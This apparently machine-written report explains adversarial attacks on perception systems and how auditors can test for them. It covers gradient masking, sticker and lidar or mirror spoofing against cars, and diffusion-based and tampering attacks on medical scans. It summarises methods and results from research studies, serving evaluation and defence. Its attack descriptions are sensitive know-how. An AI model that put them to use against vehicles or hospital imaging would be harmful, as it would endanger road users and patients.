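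Adversarial training can fail in this way because it only trains the network to resist the examples it is given. If the training attack follows the gradient, the network can learn to make the gradient useless near its training images without removing the failures slightly further away. A surrogate doesn't have this flaw, so its gradients still point towards those failures. Since Papernot and colleagues needed twice the budget, their result doesn't prove that the networks were just as weak at the original budget.

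A classifier with a single pixel x shows how masking can defeat PGD. Suppose the score for the correct label exceeds the score for the wrong one by

d(x) = 1000 × (0.52 − x)

The label is correct when d is positive, that is, when x is below 0.52. The original image has x = 0.30 and the budget is 0.25, so the attacker can reach 0.55 and change the label. PGD usually follows the gradient of the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ). At x = 0.30, d is 220, and the gradient is about 1000 × e⁻²²⁰, or 3 × 10⁻⁹³. The usual 32-bit number format can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient is rounded to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the classifier passes.

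A decision-based attack needs only the label, so masking doesn't affect it. It can start from x = 0.90, which the classifier gets wrong, and move toward the boundary at 0.52. The boundary is 0.22 from the original, so a point just beyond it is within the budget, and the black-box attack succeeds even though the white-box attack failed.

An auditor who has the weights can fix the white-box attack by using the gradient of d itself, which is −1000 everywhere. Jayasundara and colleagues found a similar problem with DETR. Attention converts raw scores into shares that add up to 1, which weakens the gradients that pass through it. Their attack lowered DETR's mAP to 7.96 when aimed at the shares and to 0.97 when aimed at the raw scores.

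New defences can recreate the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences that stronger attacks later bypass, and notes that many defences fail once the attacker knows how they work. If a manufacturer says its training method disrupts gradient attacks, the auditor needs a description of the method and a search for adversarial inputs that doesn't use gradients before accepting a good score.

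Even without such a claim, the auditor can look for signs of masking. One sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack with the same budget and goal. Another is a white-box attack that fails even when its budget lets it turn the whole image uniform grey. No classifier can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign on a grey square, so a failure at that budget is a flaw in the attack.

### Do white-box tests exaggerate the danger?

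Manufacturers can object that real attackers don't have the weights, and the classifier results partly support this objection. On the hardened ResNet-50, an attacker who saw only the scores would have fooled the model on 16% of images instead of 44%. Many attackers couldn't make that many queries. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* calls attacks with 5,000 to 100,000 queries impractical because a defence could easily detect them.

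But secrecy is a weaker barrier than these figures suggest. Someone who buys a car can query its camera system in a garage, where the manufacturer may never notice. Attackers can also choose their surrogates, and images made on DINO removed 71% of DETR's mAP without any queries to guide the search. If a manufacturer builds its detector from published pretrained weights, as *ColorFD* did for aerial photographs, those weights give attackers an excellent surrogate.

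The weights can also leak. Every car that runs its detector on board carries a copy, and an attacker who extracts one copy can prepare attacks on all cars with the same software version. Encryption makes extraction harder, but testing the detector can't show how long the encryption will hold.

Within a given perturbation budget, the same altered images make a detector fail whether or not the auditor has its weights. Having the weights only makes those images easier to find. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a white-box test can't understate the model's robustness to the worst permitted change.

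Combining the two tests image by image gives a tighter bound than either test alone. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images correctly, the white-box attack fools it on 400, and the black-box attack fools it on 150, including 30 that survived the white-box attack. The white-box test alone gives a robust accuracy of 60% on these images, and the two tests together give 57%.

Casper and colleagues argue that robustness to white-box attacks provides greater assurance than robustness to black-box ones. That holds if the white-box attack is strong. DETR's good score against EBAD provided hardly any assurance, even though EBAD used DETR's gradients.

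The manufacturers' objection is sounder as a point about likelihood. A white-box failure shows that a dangerous image exists, but not how many people could find it. Risk analyses such as the one by Pavlitska and colleagues rate impact and feasibility separately, and black-box results are useful evidence of feasibility. An auditor could report the attack success rate with no queries, after 1,000 queries and with access to the model's weights, so that an authority can judge how much the product's safety depends on keeping the weights secret.

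Access to the weights doesn't affect how realistic the budget is. With or without the weights, an attacker is less likely to be able to alter pixels inside the car's computer than to use a printed patch.

### What the auditor can state

Suppose the acceptance criterion is that at least 80% of images withstand any attack with a budget of 4/255. The hardened ResNet-50 passes against Square Attack, with 84%, but fails against AutoAttack, with 56%. The auditor can't average the two results or choose the better one, because the criterion covers all permitted changes and the AutoAttack result shows that the model doesn't meet it.

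| Black-box test | White-box test | Statement the results support | Statement they don't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The model doesn't meet the criterion. The black-box attacks tried, with the stated queries and surrogates, didn't reveal this. | Attackers without the weights can't cause these failures. |
| Fail | Pass | The product doesn't meet the criterion, and an attacker can show this without the weights. | The white-box pass is evidence of robustness. |
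| Fail | Fail | The product doesn't meet the criterion, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent the failures. | The failure rate on the road will equal either test result. |
| Pass | Pass | The stated attacks didn't push the model below the criterion. | No attack within the budget can. |

If the product fails only the black-box test, the auditor should check that both tests used the same software version, images and budget. The black-box test may also have covered the whole product while the white-box test covered only the network, in which case the fault may lie in the image resizing or the removal of duplicate boxes. If there is no such difference, the likely cause is gradient masking or a poorly chosen white-box attack, and the auditor should repeat the white-box test with an attack adapted to the model. The product has failed either way, but the manufacturer needs to know which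 part to fix.

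## Do laboratory attacks work on cars people can buy?

Some laboratory attacks work on production cars, but most attacks that fool a detector in the laboratory have failed on the cars researchers tested. In the first large-scale test of production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect. The other two hid a stop sign from one car model in every run. Lidar attacks have made test vehicles crash or stop unnecessarily, but those vehicles ran open-source driving software and weren't on sale.

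### From an algorithm to the road

Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks by how concrete the evidence for them is:

- Concreteness I: the attack works on a type of algorithm that cars use, but in an unrelated task such as detecting faces.
- Concreteness II: it works on such an algorithm in a driving task, such as reading traffic signs.
- Concreteness III: it works on a test vehicle, or on a car in a safe environment where the driver knows about the test.
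- Concreteness IV: somebody has used it against a car on the road.

These grades are unrelated to the levels of driving automation. Most of the attacks in their review reach only grade II. An attack doesn't have to pass through the grades in order, since a weakness can first be discovered on the road.

Grade III includes tests on a carmaker's finished product and on a development vehicle running downloaded software, and the result can be anything from a wrong symbol on the dashboard to a collision. An auditor reading a Grade III study should therefore also check whether the system was on sale and whether the attack made the vehicle drive incorrectly.

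### Four cars and a stop sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, which puts it at III. Later studies that tested attacks on real cars each used one car model, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested four.

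The four cars were among five models that the paper names: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The paper calls them C1 to C4 and doesn't reveal which four they are, under an agreement with the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

Wang and colleagues recreated three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from detection. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They tested these versions on five pairs of car and sign, driving each of the 30 combinations three times. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h).

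All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The six altered speed limit signs fooled none of them. The six altered stop signs never fooled C1, but two of them fooled C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for the same attacks transferred between models.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign in time. Even C2 didn't drive through a stop sign, and a driver who looks at the road might still notice a sign the car fails to display. The result would be more serious in a car that brakes for the signs it recognises.

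Three runs per combination is also a very small sample. If an attack fails all three times, its true success rate could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence), and if it succeeds all three times, the true rate could be as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues reply that a car gets many chances to detect the sign during each approach, so a few more runs would be unlikely to change the outcome. That is plausible for the same sign in the same light, but the argument doesn't cover other conditions.

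The study's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of US sales of cars with sign recognition is too high. It counts every car the five brands sold, although the study tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory had protected them. To test this, they put a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

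Such a car has to miss the sign during the whole approach for a hiding attack to succeed. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

P = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, with k = d/(nvt)

where d is the distance over which the car could normally detect the sign, n the number of equal stretches into which the tester divides it, fᵢ the share of images in stretch i in which the attack hides the sign, v the car's speed, and t the time the car needs to see a sign before it remembers it.

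Suppose an attack hides a sign in 80% of images at every distance up to 30 metres, and the car drives at 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. The attack succeeds in about 61% of approaches if the car needs a full second to memorise the sign, but in only 14% if it needs a quarter of a second. The same memory helps an attack that creates a false sign, because the car has to be fooled only once. If the car memorises signs in a quarter of a second, a false sign that the detector accepts in 20% of images ends up in the car's memory in 86% of approaches.

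When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to measurements on academic models, the three hiding attacks looked much weaker. With white-box access, their average success per image was 87%, 57% and 48%, but their estimated success per approach was 45%, 7% and 5%. One of these attacks also had a version that created false signs, with an estimated success per approach of 88%. Wang and colleagues didn't try false signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that this would be the more dangerous attack.

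The exact percentages are uncertain. The experiment showed only that one second was long enough for the cars to memorise a sign, so the researchers averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, although a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres may well also fool it at 15.

Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks either. C1 was the only car that didn't keep signs in memory, yet none of the six altered stop signs fooled it. C2 did keep them in memory and was the only car that any attack fooled. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered at least as much.

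### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Lidar attacks go further along the chain from sensor to brakes. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a roadside laser device to overwrite the distances a lidar measures. In their first road test, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detector in all measurements taken 30 to 70 metres away and in 96% of those taken 20 to 30 metres away.

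A second version of the attack targeted a lidar that marks its own pulses to recognise them. At the same speed, it hid the pedestrian in 87% of measurements between 30 and 40 metres, but in only 50% between 20 and 30 metres. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that closer range. If the attack counts as successful whenever the detector misses the pedestrian, it may have had no effect at that range.

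The second road test used a development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable dummy car. Under attack, it failed to detect the dummy and hit it at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 km/h. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist. The vehicle used a rule-based method, not a neural network, to group lidar points into objects, so the crash shows a weakness of the sensor and the software around it.

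In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used only mirrors to attack a self-driving Kia Soul EV. People can buy this car, but the researchers had fitted it with their own lidar and Autoware. Reflections created a phantom obstacle that the detector labelled as a car with up to 74% confidence, and the vehicle, driving itself at 8 km/h, came to a full stop. Mirrors also made a real traffic cone disappear from the vehicle's map of its surroundings, but the paper reports no run in which the vehicle hit the cone while driving itself.

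Researchers can test more of the driving software in simulation. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues placed printed patterns in simulated streets and tried to stop or steer cars driven by three complete driving programs from a public competition. As far as they know, nobody uses these programs in real cars.

| Study | System attacked | Concreteness | On sale? | Effect |
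|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sign recognition in four car models | III | Yes | One model didn't display a stop sign |
| Sato and colleagues, first test | Lidar on a car with a human driver | III | Lidar only | Detector missed a pedestrian |
| Sato and colleagues, second test | Development vehicle with Autoware | III | No | Crash into a dummy car; stop for a phantom wall |
| Yahia and colleagues | Kia with added lidar and Autoware | III | Car only | Stop for a phantom car |
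| Wong and colleagues | Three driving programs in a simulator | II | No | Stopping often worked across programs; steering was harder |

### Why fooling the detector may not be enough

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks caused a missed-detection rate above 70% but didn't change what the full driving software did. An attack can fail at several points between the printed pattern and the brakes.

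As a car approaches a sign, the sign's apparent size and the viewing angle both change. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 50 metres, so the camera loses the fine detail of an attack pattern. In white-box measurements by Wang and colleagues, one attack hid a stop sign in 89% of images at less than 5 metres, 3% between 15 and 20 metres, and 75% between 25 and 30 metres. Testing at only one distance could have made the attack look highly effective or almost useless.

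A printer can't reproduce every colour a computer can calculate, and sunlight changes the printed colours further. Wong and colleagues found that even simulated daylight bleached their patterns. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, so their results provide little evidence about dusk or rain.

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. The attacker therefore has to hide a pedestrian long enough for the tracker to drop the track, or from the first frame so that no track starts.

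A pattern that fools a camera leaves the lidar and radar readings unchanged, so how much sensor fusion helps depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must hide a pedestrian from all of them, but can stop the car by making one sensor detect a false obstacle. Requiring detections from two sensors makes false obstacles harder to create, but it also makes pedestrians easier to hide. Yahia and colleagues point out that at night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, so the software can't simply ignore obstacles that only one sensor detects.

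A car can stop at a stop sign it fails to detect if the sign is on its map. This didn't affect the test by Wang and colleagues, because no map included the signs they had put up on a roof. But a map helps only if the car locates itself correctly. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports lidar attacks on ground vehicles that shifted their estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. In the follow-up *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues detected such attacks by comparing the lidar's estimate with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors.

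Two of the driving programs that Wong and colleagues attacked steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the network's proposed path points too far away from it. An attack on the steering had to mislead the network and also get past such rules and the controller that turns the path into steering commands. Attacks that made a vehicle stop worked across the programs more often. These planning and control safeguards may therefore keep a car in its lane but leave it open to unnecessary stops.

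### When one missed object is enough

The same safeguards are weakest when the car has little time to brake. Suppose a lidar attack hides one pedestrian in the lane, only until the car is 20 metres away, and no other sensor detects them sooner. At 60 km/h, with the braking power and delays that the EU regulation assumes, the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h.

If a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver may notice and brake. A Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, so Pavlitska and colleagues give this failure their worst rating for controllability. Memory of earlier detections doesn't help with an object the car never detected, and it can make a single false detection last longer.

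Stopping isn't always safe either. In the mirror tests, the angle of the mirrors determined whether the phantom appeared well before a turn or only a few metres ahead. When it appeared only a few metres ahead, the vehicle braked so abruptly that a following car could have hit it. A test that records only whether the vehicle avoided a collision would count this as a pass.

### Designing a test on a proving ground

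Authorities already test cars on tracks for type-approval, and the same equipment is suitable for attack tests. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe positioning systems accurate to about a centimetre, robots that operate a car's controls, and standardised dummies on platforms that a car can drive over. They warn that manufacturers could tune a system to the standard dummies without making it better at detecting people in different clothes. An attack test should therefore include several dummies and outfits, as well as several prints of each pattern.

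#### What to vary

The tester should vary the light, the direction of the sun, the car's speed, its path towards the object and, where the facility allows it, the weather. Distance changes anyway as the car approaches. Speed matters because a slower car captures more images of a sign and has more chances to recognise it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h but 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so it captures about six times as many images at the lower speed. The rooftop tests may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

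Each test series also needs runs without the attack and runs with a plain patch of the same size. The lidar results at 20 to 30 metres show the need for these controls. If a detector misses half of all pedestrians even without an attack, a tester who runs only the attack will blame it for failures it didn't cause.

A car that has just detected the unaltered sign may still have it in memory when the tester puts up the altered one, which can spoil the comparison. The tester should drive past the sign's position before each new run and check that the display has cleared.

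#### How many runs

If a system completes 30 runs without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 10%. Testing every combination of three light levels, two speeds and two approach paths 30 times would take 360 runs. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours for 42 runs, or about three minutes each. At that pace, 360 runs would take about 18 hours, and the daylight would change during that time.

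A faster plan is to run each set of conditions three times, which takes less than two hours, and then do 30 new runs under the worst set. Three pass-or-fail results give little information, so the tester should choose the worst set by a finer measure, such as how far away the car was when it first recognised the object. The first three runs under those conditions shouldn't count towards the 30, because the tester chose the conditions based on how badly those runs went.

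#### What to record

With black-box access, the tester can record the car's position, speed, braking, steering and dashboard display, along with the light level and software version. That is enough to tell whether the vehicle failed. To find out why, the tester also needs the sensor data, the detected objects, the tracker's output and the planned path, all timed by the same clock. Yahia and colleagues recorded the vehicle's map of occupied space, object list and control signals this way, and could trace the phantom from the lidar to the brakes.

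*AD²* (2026) measures how complete driving software performs normally in simulation, then attacks it and compares traffic violations and route completion. On a track, the tester should report collisions and impact speeds separately, because a combined score can hide a crash if the rest of the drive went well.

The test report should state component failures even if the vehicle passes. Suppose a pattern hides the dummy from the camera in every run, but the radar detects it and the car stops each time. The car meets a requirement to avoid the collision, but its safety depends on the radar. The tester can repeat the runs in heavy rain or with the radar covered to find out how much protection is left.

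### If nobody has attacked a car on the road

Manufacturers can object that no criminal is known to have used these attacks. In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues wrote that people generally assume real incidents with vision systems are not malicious, and that ordinary software vulnerabilities seem more common in practice. The later lidar papers by Sato and colleagues and by Yahia and colleagues treat attacks on public roads only as a possibility. On the published evidence, deliberate attacks on a car's perception have not reached concreteness IV.

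The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an attack could easily look like an ordinary error. The event records that the EU requires don't have to include camera images, and someone can remove a sticker before investigators arrive. Attackers may also have more motive as driverless services spread. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers might want to damage the reputation of such a service. The researchers warned companies that use lidar before publishing their results.

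The objection does affect testing priorities. The crashes that led to the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving involved poor visibility, so an authority with few days on a track should spend most of them on fog, glare and darkness. It could still fit in a first test with printed patterns, which takes 36 short runs, and extend the test if the car recognises the object much later with the pattern than without it.

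## How easily are medical image readers misled, and would a clinician notice?

Many attacks on cars fail at some step between printing a pattern and affecting the brakes. An attack on a medical scan faces fewer obstacles, because the attacker changes a file and the software reads the changed numbers directly. In the laboratory, such attacks have misled most of the medical image classifiers tested, often without changing what a clinician sees in the image. These were research models, and there doesn't appear to be a published attack on a marketed image reader. The performance problems that researchers have documented in working hospitals come from ordinary differences between sites.

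### Recent attacks

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked three networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Instead of adding noise to the pixels, they had the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw each X-ray:

1. Encode the X-ray as a compact list of numbers and add noise to the list.
2. Let the generator remove the noise, guided by a short text prompt that contains one made-up word.
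3. Decode the result into a new X-ray and run the classifier on it.
4. Adjust how the generator interprets the prompt so that the classifier does worse, and repeat.

The last step uses the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack. It has no fixed perturbation budget, but it keeps the successful result closest to the original.

Pal and colleagues measured the attack's effect by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the three networks scored between 0.68 and 0.79 before the attack and between 0.39 and 0.56 after it. When they had to recognise 15 diseases, their scores fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49. Adversarial training helped only a little, raising one network's score under attack from 0.44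 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 on unaltered images.

The paper also reports that redrawing works better than PGD, but its PGD attack was probably weak. On the atelectasis task, PGD lowered two of the three networks' scores by less than 0.02, although other researchers have used it to reduce chest X-ray classifiers to zero accuracy. As with DETR, such a small effect from a white-box attack is stronger evidence of a weak attack than of a robust model.

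A study of CT scans comes closer to testing a detector. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) attacks a network that helps hospitals choose good scanner settings by detecting and locating faint objects in a phantom. The stronger white-box attack succeeded in close to 50% of cases. Adversarial training cut this to 7% for detection, and to 13% when the training also covered location, with no loss of ordinary performance. This is a much better result than for the chest X-rays, though a phantom is much simpler than a patient.

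*CoRPA* (2025) describes a black-box attack, which doesn't need access to the model's internals. The attack changes clinical concepts in a radiology report and generates a matching X-ray. Models that resisted ordinary attacks did much worse on these images. However, if the new X-ray shows different signs of disease, the model's new answer may be correct, so a clinician has to check the images before anyone counts the new answers as errors.

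The broadest test in pathology used the noise pattern by Wang and colleagues, which disrupted seven foundation models. On the original kind of tissue, accuracy fell by about half with Prov-GigaPath and almost to guessing with UNI2-h, the model used to design the pattern. Although the pattern is called universal, it had less effect on images of six tumour types from another collection, where accuracy fell by about 20% across the models. Wang and colleagues warn that such patterns could compromise even FDA-regulated products, but they didn't test any.

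The evidence on marketed products comes from ordinary, unaltered images. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared eight commercial products with 204 radiologists on chest X-rays and mammograms. The products had lower sensitivity than the radiologists (71% versus 91%) but higher specificity (93% versus 90%).

### What earlier studies found

Much of the debate about motives goes back to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), a preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, who published another article on the subject in 2019. In the preprint, they attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to zero on all three. Attacks computed on a surrogate model reduced accuracy to 0.01% for retinas, 15.1% for chest X-rays and 37.9% for skin.

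Finlayson and colleagues argued that people in the healthcare system have the opportunity and the incentive to use such images for fraud. For example, if an insurer's software decides from a scan whether to pay for a treatment, a clinic that profits from the treatment could alter the scan before submitting it. The clinic already has the file, so it wouldn't have to break into a computer system.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, examined what makes a good surrogate. They compared networks that started from random weights with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 levels, and couldn't query the target. The table gives the target's AUROC:

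| Target and surrogate | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Randomly started target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both randomly started, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
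| Both randomly started, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pre-training improved the classifier most on retina photographs, where it also made the attacks transfer best. On tissue images, it didn't improve the classifier and made the attacks transfer less well. Attacks were also less effective when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but was trained on data from different patients. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advised developers not to rely only on standard pre-trained networks and public data.

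Pathology has since moved in the opposite direction, with developers now building on large foundation models trained on tissue images. Wang and colleagues could download all seven models they used from Hugging Face, a public platform. An attacker who guesses which model a product uses has most of what a perfect surrogate requires. Wang and colleagues allowed image changes nearly eight times as large as Bortsova and colleagues did, so comparing their results doesn't establish that pathology software has become easier to attack.

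Image generators have changed more clearly. In 2019, faking a tumour meant training a special network on medical scans. Pal and colleagues later used a general-purpose generator and had to retrain only the part that processes the prompt.

### What an attacker needs in a hospital

A person with a printed patch can attack a passing car without touching it, but altering a scan requires access to the file. The scanner sends the file over the hospital's network to an archive called a PACS, from which radiologists and software retrieve it. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that an outsider could intercept and alter scans on the way. They did this in a covert penetration test at a working hospital by connecting a small device to a CT scanner.

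They also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Hospitals don't seem to have solved the problem since. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that radiology departments have become particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks, and that American radiology and imaging societies have issued new security guidelines. Exposed servers make it reasonable to assume that an attacker could access the files, but they don't prove that the attacker could change a scan before the software reads it.

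Attackers who have the image file don't have to deal with printing, daylight or viewing angles. Medical images are also highly standardised: chest X-rays show the same organs in roughly the same place, whereas a stop sign can appear anywhere in a camera image and at any size. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, cites this standardisation as a possible reason why medical images are easier to attack than natural ones. Standardisation may also help defenders. *LatAtk* cites research by Ma and colleagues, who needed smaller changes to mislead medical classifiers than ordinary ones but found that software could easily detect the altered images.

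Errors in reading medical images can take much longer to surface than driving errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in the UK for 39 months to count interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between two screening appointments. If an attacker hid a tumour, the hospital couldn't prove the tampering after such a delay unless it had kept an unaltered copy of the scan.

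### Would a clinician notice?

A clinician can protect the patient by noticing that somebody has altered the image, or by making the right diagnosis anyway. If the change is too faint to see, the clinician can still find a tumour because it remains visible in the image.

Pal and colleagues tested whether redrawing X-rays changed a clinician's diagnosis. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn X-rays in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the test with several diseases. The other 26.2% are poor evidence against the software, because the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease. The study seems to have used a single clinician, and it doesn't report how often that clinician would change a diagnosis on rereading an unaltered X-ray.

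Radiologists do much worse when an attacker changes the visible anatomy. Mirsky and colleagues used a generative model to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, then gave three radiologists 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and called 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after learning about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

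A good detector should report a convincing fake tumour, so that result doesn't show that the screening model was fragile. Making the network more robust wouldn't help, but having the scanner digitally sign every file would, because the signature would reveal later changes.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did something similar with mammograms. Their altered images changed the software's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists then tried to tell the altered images from real ones in a mixed set. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and experience didn't seem to help.

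The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and took the test again with new images. One reader's detection rate for altered images rose from 51% to 65%, but the share of real images that the reader recognised as real fell from 65% to 49%. At that rate, the reader would question about half of all genuine mammograms in a hospital.

A 2026 study used entirely AI-generated X-rays. According to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, 41% of 17 radiologists who had not been warned noticed the AI-generated images. Once they knew the set contained fakes, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that published the study, reports no link between accuracy and years of experience.

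| Study | Images | What the readers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Redrawn chest X-rays | Diagnosis | Unchanged in 95.9% (one disease) or 73.8% (several) |
| Mirsky and colleagues | CT scans with cancers added or removed | Diagnosis | 99% and 94% wrong; 60% and 87% after a warning |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mammograms with cancers added or removed | Real or fake | 29% to 71% of fakes recognised |
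| The Straits Times | Entirely artificial X-rays | Real or fake | 75% accuracy after a warning |

None of these studies shows how a radiologist reacts when shown both an altered image and the software's wrong answer. A radiologist who would have found a faint nodule without the software may dismiss it because the software didn't flag it. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on radiologists' diagnoses to later research. If the software removes apparently normal scans from the radiologist's list, no one sees the image and can catch the error.

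### Compared with a new scanner

The UK breast-screening study first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 archived mammograms, where it found more cancers than the first human reader (54% sensitivity against 44%). The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The ordinary shift between the earlier images and the new ones was large enough that they had to recalibrate the software's threshold.

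Suppose software flags every mammogram that scores above 0.50, including those of 600 out of 10,000 healthy women. If a new scanner raises all scores by 0.05, the software might flag 900 of these women instead. Its AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed, and raising the threshold to 0.55 restores the old result. Pal and colleagues' attack lowered a network's AUROC to 0.39, which means healthy images tended to outscore diseased ones. Changing the threshold could not have corrected that ranking.

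X-ray dose and tissue stain can also shift the scores, because a lower dose makes a scan noisier and pathology laboratories use dyes whose shades vary. But random noise as weak as a typical attack does little harm. When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixels in their attack patterns, AUROC fell by at most 0.01 at the budget used in the table. At three times that budget, one type of shuffled pattern lowered the retina classifier's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73. A change of scanner can alter contrast and sharpness as well as noise, so testers can't use these results to predict its effect.

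For a given image, a deliberate attack usually does far more damage than a new scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments in which attacks with a budget of 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, that budget allows a change of about one grey level in 255. But an attacker has to reach each file, while a new scanner affects every patient scanned on it.

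Neither kind of research has measured much harm to patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers have evaluated only 3 of 1,357 authorised devices for effects on outcomes such as death or readmission. On the present evidence, ordinary shift is the larger practical problem, because it has already affected software in clinical use. No one has reported a patient harmed by an adversarial example, though a hospital could easily mistake such a case for an ordinary error.

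### A test for a detection device

An assessor could use the same scans to test a system against both ordinary shifts and attacks. For a lung-nodule detector, the set might contain 200 patients with nodules and 800 without, from several hospitals and makes of scanner. With archived scans, the assessor can choose patients whose outcomes are already known. If the hospital has followed the patients for two or three years, its records will include cancers that everybody missed at first.

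The assessor should fix the threshold before the test, at the value hospitals use. Pal and colleagues used 0.5 for atelectasis. Zhou and colleagues used 0.5 for mammograms, and their software found only 44 of 74 cancers even without an attack. Hospitals may use a quite different threshold. If the manufacturer lets hospitals recalibrate it, the assessor should also test the recalibration procedure, using separate scans.

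The assessor should alter each scan in the file that leaves the scanner, before any preprocessing. Zhou and colleagues, for example, shrank mammograms from as much as 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408. If software shrinks an image this much by averaging neighbouring pixels, noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel falls to less than half its original strength. Adding the noise afterwards would therefore make the product look worse than it is. Altering the original file also ensures that radiologists see the same changes as the software.

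To test ordinary shifts, the assessor can simulate a lower dose, add motion blur and change the sharpness in steps, then compare some of the results with real phantom scans. One attack run should try to hide nodules and another should try to create them. Each attack needs a control with the same pattern shuffled, as in Bortsova and colleagues' study. If the assessor uses a generator to redraw scans, radiologists who don't know the software's answer should first confirm that the nodule is still visible.

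A report might contain results like these, which are invented:

| Condition | Nodule patients flagged (sensitivity) | Healthy patients not flagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 180 of 200 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Half the dose | 168 of 200 (84%) | 704 of 800 (88%) |
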